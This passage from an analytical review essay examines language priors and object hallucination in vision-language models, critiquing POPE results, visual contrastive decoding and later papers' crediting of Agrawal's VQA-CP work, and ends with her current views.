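Their figures don't support this conclusion for absent objects. The precision and recall they report imply that about 82% of LLaVA's wrong answers concerned objects that *were* in the image (own calculation). Always answering "present" would therefore have scored 82%, almost as much as the encoder did. On the absent objects, the encoder wrongly indicated "present" about 85% of the time (own calculation), although a different similarity threshold might change that. The test suggests that the encoder had detected many of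 the objects LLaVA wrongly reported as absent, but it gives no reason to rule out the encoder as a cause when LLaVA reported objects that weren't there.

### Subtracting the prior

If priors cause hallucinations, weakening them should make hallucinations rarer. Leng, Zhang and colleagues, in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding*, run the model twice, once with the original image $v$ and once with a copy $v'$ obscured by random noise. The noisy copy pushes the model back on its expectations. They then subtract part of the second result from the first:

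$$p_{\text{vcd}}(y \mid v, v', x) = \text{softmax}\big[(1+\alpha)\,\text{logit}(y \mid v, x) - \alpha\,\text{logit}(y \mid v', x)\big]$$

Here $x$ is the text, a logit is the model's raw score for a possible next word, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The weight $\alpha$ controls how much to subtract and is usually 1.

One of their examples is a photograph of a black banana. With the clear image, "black" scores 16.72 and "yellow" 11.27. With the noisy image, "yellow" scores higher, at 14.74 to 12.57. The adjusted score is $2 \times 16.72 - 12.57 = 20.87$ for "black" and $2 \times 11.27 - 14.74 = 7.80$ for "yellow". The correct answer's lead is therefore more than double its lead with the clear image alone.

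The method can also reverse an answer. Suppose "yes" scores 2.0 and "no" 1.6 with the clear image, and 1.8 and 0.6 with the noisy one. The adjusted scores are 2.2 for "yes" and 2.6 for "no". The noisy result also reflects useful knowledge, such as grammar, so the method considers only words that had at least a tenth of the top word's probability with the clear image.

Ramakrishnan, Agrawal and Lee's adversarial training also contrasts the full model with one that lacks the image, but it retrains the model, whereas contrastive decoding leaves the weights unchanged. Both methods risk discarding correct priors and can move answers away from the prior without improving the model's use of the image.

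The POPE results show why that second risk matters. The table covers the adversarial setting on photographs from MSCOCO, the dataset used in the original POPE tests. The accuracies and the shares of present objects that models reported come from Leng and colleagues. The shares of absent objects that models reported are calculated here from their precision and recall figures.

| Model | Decoding | Accuracy (%) | Present objects reported (%) | Absent objects reported (%) |
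|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | Ordinary | 79.0 | 72.8 | 14.8 |
| | Contrastive | 80.9 | 83.3 | 21.5 |
| Qwen-VL | Ordinary | 82.3 | 72.6 | 8.1 |
| | Contrastive | 84.3 | 82.1 | 13.5 |
| InstructBLIP | Ordinary | 75.8 | 79.0 | 27.3 |
| | Contrastive | 79.6 | 79.4 | 20.3 |

Accuracy rose for all three models, but only InstructBLIP hallucinated less. LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen-VL gained accuracy by finding more of the objects that were present, and they also reported absent objects more often. A greater tendency to answer "yes" would explain much of the change in these two models. An improvement on POPE therefore doesn't establish that priors were causing hallucinations.

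Ren and colleagues use nearly the same formula, but they remove the image instead of adding noise, and one version of their method subtracts more when the outputs with and without the image are similar. In the same adversarial setting, that version raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy from 79.0% to 83.8%. Chen and colleagues found that it barely changed the accuracy of the newer Qwen3-VL-32B. It changed 572 of the model's answers to 9,000 POPE questions, correcting 299 and introducing 273 errors. On POPEv2, a related test with 140 questions, it turned 12 correct answers about absent objects into wrong ones and corrected none.

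Subtraction works better on images that contradict common sense. Chen and colleagues built a method that estimates the prior for each possible answer, determines how much of it to subtract, and changes the original answer only when another scores clearly higher after the adjustment. It raised Qwen3-VL-32B's accuracy on these images from 66.5% to 74.3%, and accuracy on ordinary images did not fall. When they shuffled the prior scores among the possible answers, nearly all of the improvement disappeared. This is fairly good evidence that the model's preference for particular answers caused some of the errors.

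Still, 59 of the original 77 errors remained or were replaced by new ones. On POPE, the method changed only 17 answers and corrected six. The method is conservative and was fitted to a different kind of question, so its failure to help on POPE is weak evidence by itself. But together with the other results on Qwen3-VL-32B, it suggests that a removable prior is not the main reason this model reports absent objects.

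Priors are also often right. When Chen and colleagues subtracted a fixed share of the prior from every yes/no answer given by LLaVA-1.6-34B, accuracy rose by 33.0 points on the strange images but fell by 13.9 points on the ordinary ones. Most photographs are ordinary, so a model that always discounted the prior could easily become less accurate in everyday use.

### Misleading sights and leading questions

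Other parts of an image can mislead a model as much as the text does. Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Words Speak Louder Than Images*, asked models to fill a gap in a caption. In one picture, women are playing soccer on a beach while men play volleyball. Given "Some women are playing __ on the beach", a model may choose "volleyball", which is likely from the wording alone and also appears in the picture.

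They compared cases in which a model kept the wrong word it had predicted from the text alone with cases in which it used the image to correct that word. When four models kept the wrong word, they still usually answered "yes" correctly to questions about what the image showed, such as whether soccer was being played and whether the women were playing it. But they rejected false descriptions, such as the women playing volleyball, in only 16–30% of these cases, compared with 53–61% of the cases in which they had corrected the word.

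Fang and colleagues conclude that rejecting misleading visual cues is a critical step. That seems plausible, but the correct answer was always "yes" for the first two kinds of question and always "no" for the last. A model that tends to answer "yes", as several did on POPE, would produce much the same pattern.

Their most direct test of the prior changed only the wording. In a caption about a girl smelling a mushroom, for example, they replaced "holding up to her" with "holding in front of her", which made the wrong word less likely from the text alone. Such changes could alter the model's final choice although it had answered every question about the image correctly both times. Because this was an intervention, it shows that wording can affect the answer even when the model has apparently recognized the relevant details in the image.

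Fang and colleagues selected their examples to demonstrate that this can happen, so the examples don't show how often it does. They also note that rewording changes more than the strength of the prior. When models understood the picture well enough to answer all the questions about it correctly, they filled the gap correctly 90–96% of the time, even when the prior very strongly favoured a wrong word.

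The form of a question also affects the answer. Chen and colleagues asked about the same facts in four ways, without images, and reversed the order of the two claims each time. Depending on the phrasing, LLaVA-1.6-34B consistently favoured the ordinary answer in between zero and 46.5% of cases. Some of what looks like an expectation about the world is therefore a tendency to answer "yes" or to favour the claim that comes first.

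Other questions presuppose the object, like the request for a license plate number that Gemini-3-Pro answered without an image. The text also causes the hallucination in this case, but the model need not expect such scenes to contain license plates in general, because the question already implies that there is one.

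## How far does later work credit and extend the diagnosis?

Later papers often credit Agrawal's work, but usually only in a clause, and they tend to adopt the idea without the method. This is partly because VQA-CP works by controlling what a model learns in training, and people who test today's commercial models have no say in how companies train them. The idea also had several authors from the start.

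### A diagnosis with several authors

Agrawal wrote the 2015 *VQA* paper, which included the blind baseline, with six co-authors. Later papers usually cite it as "Antol et al.", after Stanislaw Antol, the first author of the conference version, so this part of Agrawal's contribution is easy to miss in a reference list.

A year later, Peng Zhang, Yash Goyal and colleagues addressed the bias in yes/no questions in *Yin and Yang* (2016). They had people alter clip-art scenes until the answer flipped. Goyal and colleagues then extended the idea of paired images to photographs and other kinds of question. Neither conference paper lists Agrawal as an author.

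Only Dhruv Batra and Devi Parikh co-wrote all three of these papers as well as the 2016 study of model behaviour and the VQA-CP paper. Agrawal led the last two, whose distinctive contributions are the behavioural tests and testing a model on priors that differ from the ones it learned. The blind baseline and the paired images came from the wider group.

### What the citations credit

Of eight papers from 2023 to 2026 on blind answering, priors or object hallucination, six cite Agrawal's studies of 2016 to 2018. All eight deal with problems closely related to hers, so the proportion can't be used to estimate how often the wider literature cites those studies.

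Lee and colleagues, who built VLind-Bench, adopt the concept of "language prior" and credit the term to the VQA community, citing the VQA-CP paper. They also narrow the concept by separating it from what they call commonsense bias, a model's tendency to reject anything that contradicts common sense, even when a written description states it. A model that called every banana yellow might have either problem, and VQA-CP was not designed to distinguish them.

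Luo and colleagues cite a 2016 paper by Agrawal, presumably the behaviour study, for the general point that models rely on learned priors and sometimes overlook the image. They credit the design of ViLP, which pairs each question with several images, to Goyal and colleagues, and that seems right.

Lovenia, Dai and colleagues (2024) make the most direct link to hallucination in *Negative Object Presence Evaluation (NOPE) to Measure Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*. They generated about 29,500 questions whose correct answer is a word such as "none", "nobody" or "zero", and combined them with similar questions from older datasets. All ten models they tested on the combined set scored below 10%. They see object hallucination as a sign of two deeper faults in the models, over-reliance on "unimodal priors", for which they cite the VQA-CP paper among others, and "statistical bias",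 for which they cite the 2016 study among others.

Their experiments don't test this explanation, but it fits their finding that only about 0.4% of the answers in existing VQA datasets are of this negative kind. A model trained on those datasets would learn to expect an object. But the models with that training did slightly better on the negative questions than the models without it. Some of the models without it may have lost marks for phrasing, so this doesn't refute the explanation, but the rarity of negative answers in VQA data can hardly be the whole cause.

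In their review of earlier work, Singla and colleagues correctly credit the VQA-CP paper with exposing over-reliance on language priors by shifting the link between questions and answers. But their introduction gets this backwards, listing distribution shift among the things that "let models guess correctly without looking". A model that guesses from its training answers does worse when the priors change. They also credit Goyal and colleagues with showing that models could answer from the question alone, which the 2015 paper had already shown.

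In *Mirage*, Asadi and colleagues cite the VQA-CP paper twice, once as one of four works on flaws such as questions that models can answer without the image. They also cite it, with one other paper, for a list of question types that includes questions with weak distractors (wrong options that are easy to rule out). VQA-CP gives models no options, so that item must come from the other paper.

Their explanation of why models ignore images is close to the one in the 2016 study. They argue that training rewards predicting the right next word, and that prior knowledge is often the easiest way to predict it. They cite Anna Rohrbach's paper on hallucination in captions and two surveys of multimodal models for this, but none of Agrawal's papers. Chen and colleagues, who tested models on two-headed dogs, make the briefest mention, citing the VQA-CP paper as one of eleven works in a bracket.

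*Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?*, which introduced MMStar, cites none of Agrawal's papers. The first issue in its section "Two Overlooked Issues" is that many questions don't need the image. Goyal and colleagues had built their benchmark to address this problem, but the paper cites them only as the source of an early benchmark too narrow for modern models. However, its complaint concerns evaluations of large vision-language models, where the point probably did need repeating. The second issue, leakage, was also much less of a worry for the early VQA models.

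The omission in the POPE paper is odder because, of the eight papers, it has the hypothesis most like the original one. Li and colleagues suggest that models hallucinate objects that are common in the data for visual instruction tuning, the stage of training at which a model learns to follow instructions about images. Most of that data was built on MSCOCO, which also supplied the photographs for the VQA dataset. Yet they cite neither the 2016 study nor the VQA-CP paper. (The "Agrawal et al., 2019" in their text refers to Harsh Agrawal.) They do cite the 2015 *VQA* paper, *Yin and Yang* and Goyal and colleagues, but only as examples of the visual question answering task.

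### Where the prior comes from now

In 2018, a researcher could find a VQA model's likely prior by counting the answers in its training data. Today's models learn most of their priors from web text, so researchers can't find them by counting answers in the same way.

Luo and colleagues point to an imbalance in training data, since the image-text data used to train a vision-language model is several orders of magnitude smaller than the text its language model learned from. Developers also often keep the language model's weights fixed while connecting it to the image encoder, which tends to preserve its biases. This explanation is plausible, but if it is right, larger language models might be expected to rely on priors more, and Lee and colleagues found the reverse on VLind-Bench. Perhaps larger models have stronger priors but are also better at overriding them.

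Models still learn priors from single datasets. The text-only model that beat radiologists, for example, had learned from its benchmark's own training questions. But an outsider now usually can't tell a pattern learned from one dataset apart from general knowledge or leakage.

VQA-CP also has no direct equivalent for these models. Outside evaluators can't retrain GPT or Gemini on a chosen part of the data, and a model trained on much of the web may have already seen the test part. Agrawal and colleagues wrote in 2022 that out-of-distribution testing is "hard to define" for models that have learned from so much data. Asadi and colleagues add that public benchmarks inevitably end up in training data, so even a new one soon goes out of date.

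Evaluators can change the image instead, as VLind-Bench and ViLP do. They don't need to see the training data to guess that a model expects soccer balls to be round. But this approach gives up an advantage of VQA-CP, whose training and test images are of the same kind. A cube-shaped soccer ball contradicts the prior, but it also looks unfamiliar, and a model might fail for either reason.

### Invented evidence

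The form of the answers has also changed. VQA models used to pick answers from a fixed list, a practice that Agrawal and colleagues criticised in 2022. They calculated that a model limited to the common answers in VQA v2 could score at most 43.6% on VizWiz, a set of questions that visually impaired people asked about their own photographs. They argued for models that write their answers, as vision-language models now do.

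A model that writes freely can also make up evidence for its answer. A VQA model that answered "white" without using the image gave no reason. Asadi and colleagues asked models what tissue was on a microscope slide without supplying an image. GPT-5 answered kidney and described the kidney's filtering units, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle and described the branching fibers. When asked what language a newspaper was in, one configuration of Gemini-3-Pro answered Spanish and another answered Chinese, and both quoted text from the imaginary page.

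Asadi and colleagues distinguish this from ordinary hallucination, where a model adds false details to an input it was given. Here the model makes up the whole image, and its final answer can still be correct. A detailed description is therefore poor evidence that a model used the image. The early VQA papers don't deal with this problem, which could hardly arise with models that mostly answered in one word.

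Models' answers about missing images may also show how a prior learned from text differs from real frequencies. Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini-3-Pro 200 times to diagnose each of five kinds of medical image, without supplying any images. Overall, it named a disease much more often than it reported a normal result or failed to give a diagnosis. Medical writing is mostly about illness, so a model that learned from it might well favour disease. But the researchers also told the model that an image was attached and asked for a "final diagnosis", which would push it towards finding something wrong.

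### Agrawal's later position

In 2022, Agrawal and colleagues still held that models were overfitting to answer priors and lacked "sufficient visual grounding". They had tested whether pretraining on captioned images would fix this. In the version of ALBEF that generates its answers, pretraining on 14 million images raised accuracy on VQA-CP from 36.6% to 49.6%. But accuracy on VQA v2 rose too, so the gap between the two tests shrank only from 24.8 points to 22.5. In the version that picks answers from a list, the gap grew slightly.

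CF-VQA, a method that explicitly corrects for language bias, lost only about 10 points. Agrawal and colleagues took this as a sign that such corrections help more than newer architectures or more pretraining data. This interpretation is hard to reconcile with the warning about such methods that they cite in the same paper.

They also described a dependence on question wording that, as far as they knew, nobody had reported in VQA models before. In the VQA v2 training data, questions with the answer "chair" mostly ask what someone is sitting on. In another dataset, they mostly ask "What kind of furniture is ...?". When a model trained on VQA v2 was tested on that dataset, its accuracy on "chair" questions fell from 48% to 38%. The images also differed, so the wording may not account for the whole drop.

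Agrawal is now at the University of Montreal and spends one day a week at Google DeepMind. In a talk abstract posted by MS2Discovery (2025), a Canadian research institute, on a page dated November 2025, she writes that vision-language models "still fail embarrassingly" at tasks such as counting objects, understanding spatial relationships and representing different cultures accurately.

She sounded more optimistic three months later in AIhub's *From Visual Question Answering to multimodal learning* (2026), an interview about her career. She recalled that the VQA models of her PhD years "wouldn't pay attention to the content of the image", a weakness she called "quite prevalent at that time". She said that many of the easier problems of five or ten years ago are now solved and that models have mastered basic perception skills.

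Counting objects seems to be a basic perception skill, so the two statements are in some tension. But the abstract sets out open problems, while the interview looks back over ten years of progress. The phrase "at that time" describes the past and isn't a claim that language bias has gone.

As evidence of progress, Agrawal told AIhub that performance on the VQA dataset had improved by about 25% in ten years. The argument in her VQA-CP paper implies that a score on an ordinary split can't show whether a model still relies on priors. But a blind model scored only 43% on VQA v2 in that paper, so priors alone seem unlikely to have produced a gain of that size.

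Evidence from later in 2026 partly supports Agrawal's diagnosis. GPT-6 Astra clearly used the images and videos in *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, but Qwen3-VL-32B's errors on strange images still tended towards the ordinary answer. A model can be good at perception in general and still rely on learned priors when an image is unusual.

Some of the failures in Agrawal's 2025 abstract may be a new form of the reliance on language priors she criticized earlier. Chen and colleagues found that when models answered questions about strange images incorrectly, their answers matched the ones they preferred without seeing the image. This happened especially often in questions about counting and relations, two of the three areas she names. Agrawal doesn't make that connection herself. Neither the abstract nor the interview mentions hallucination, so they don't show whether she thinks language priors cause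 it.
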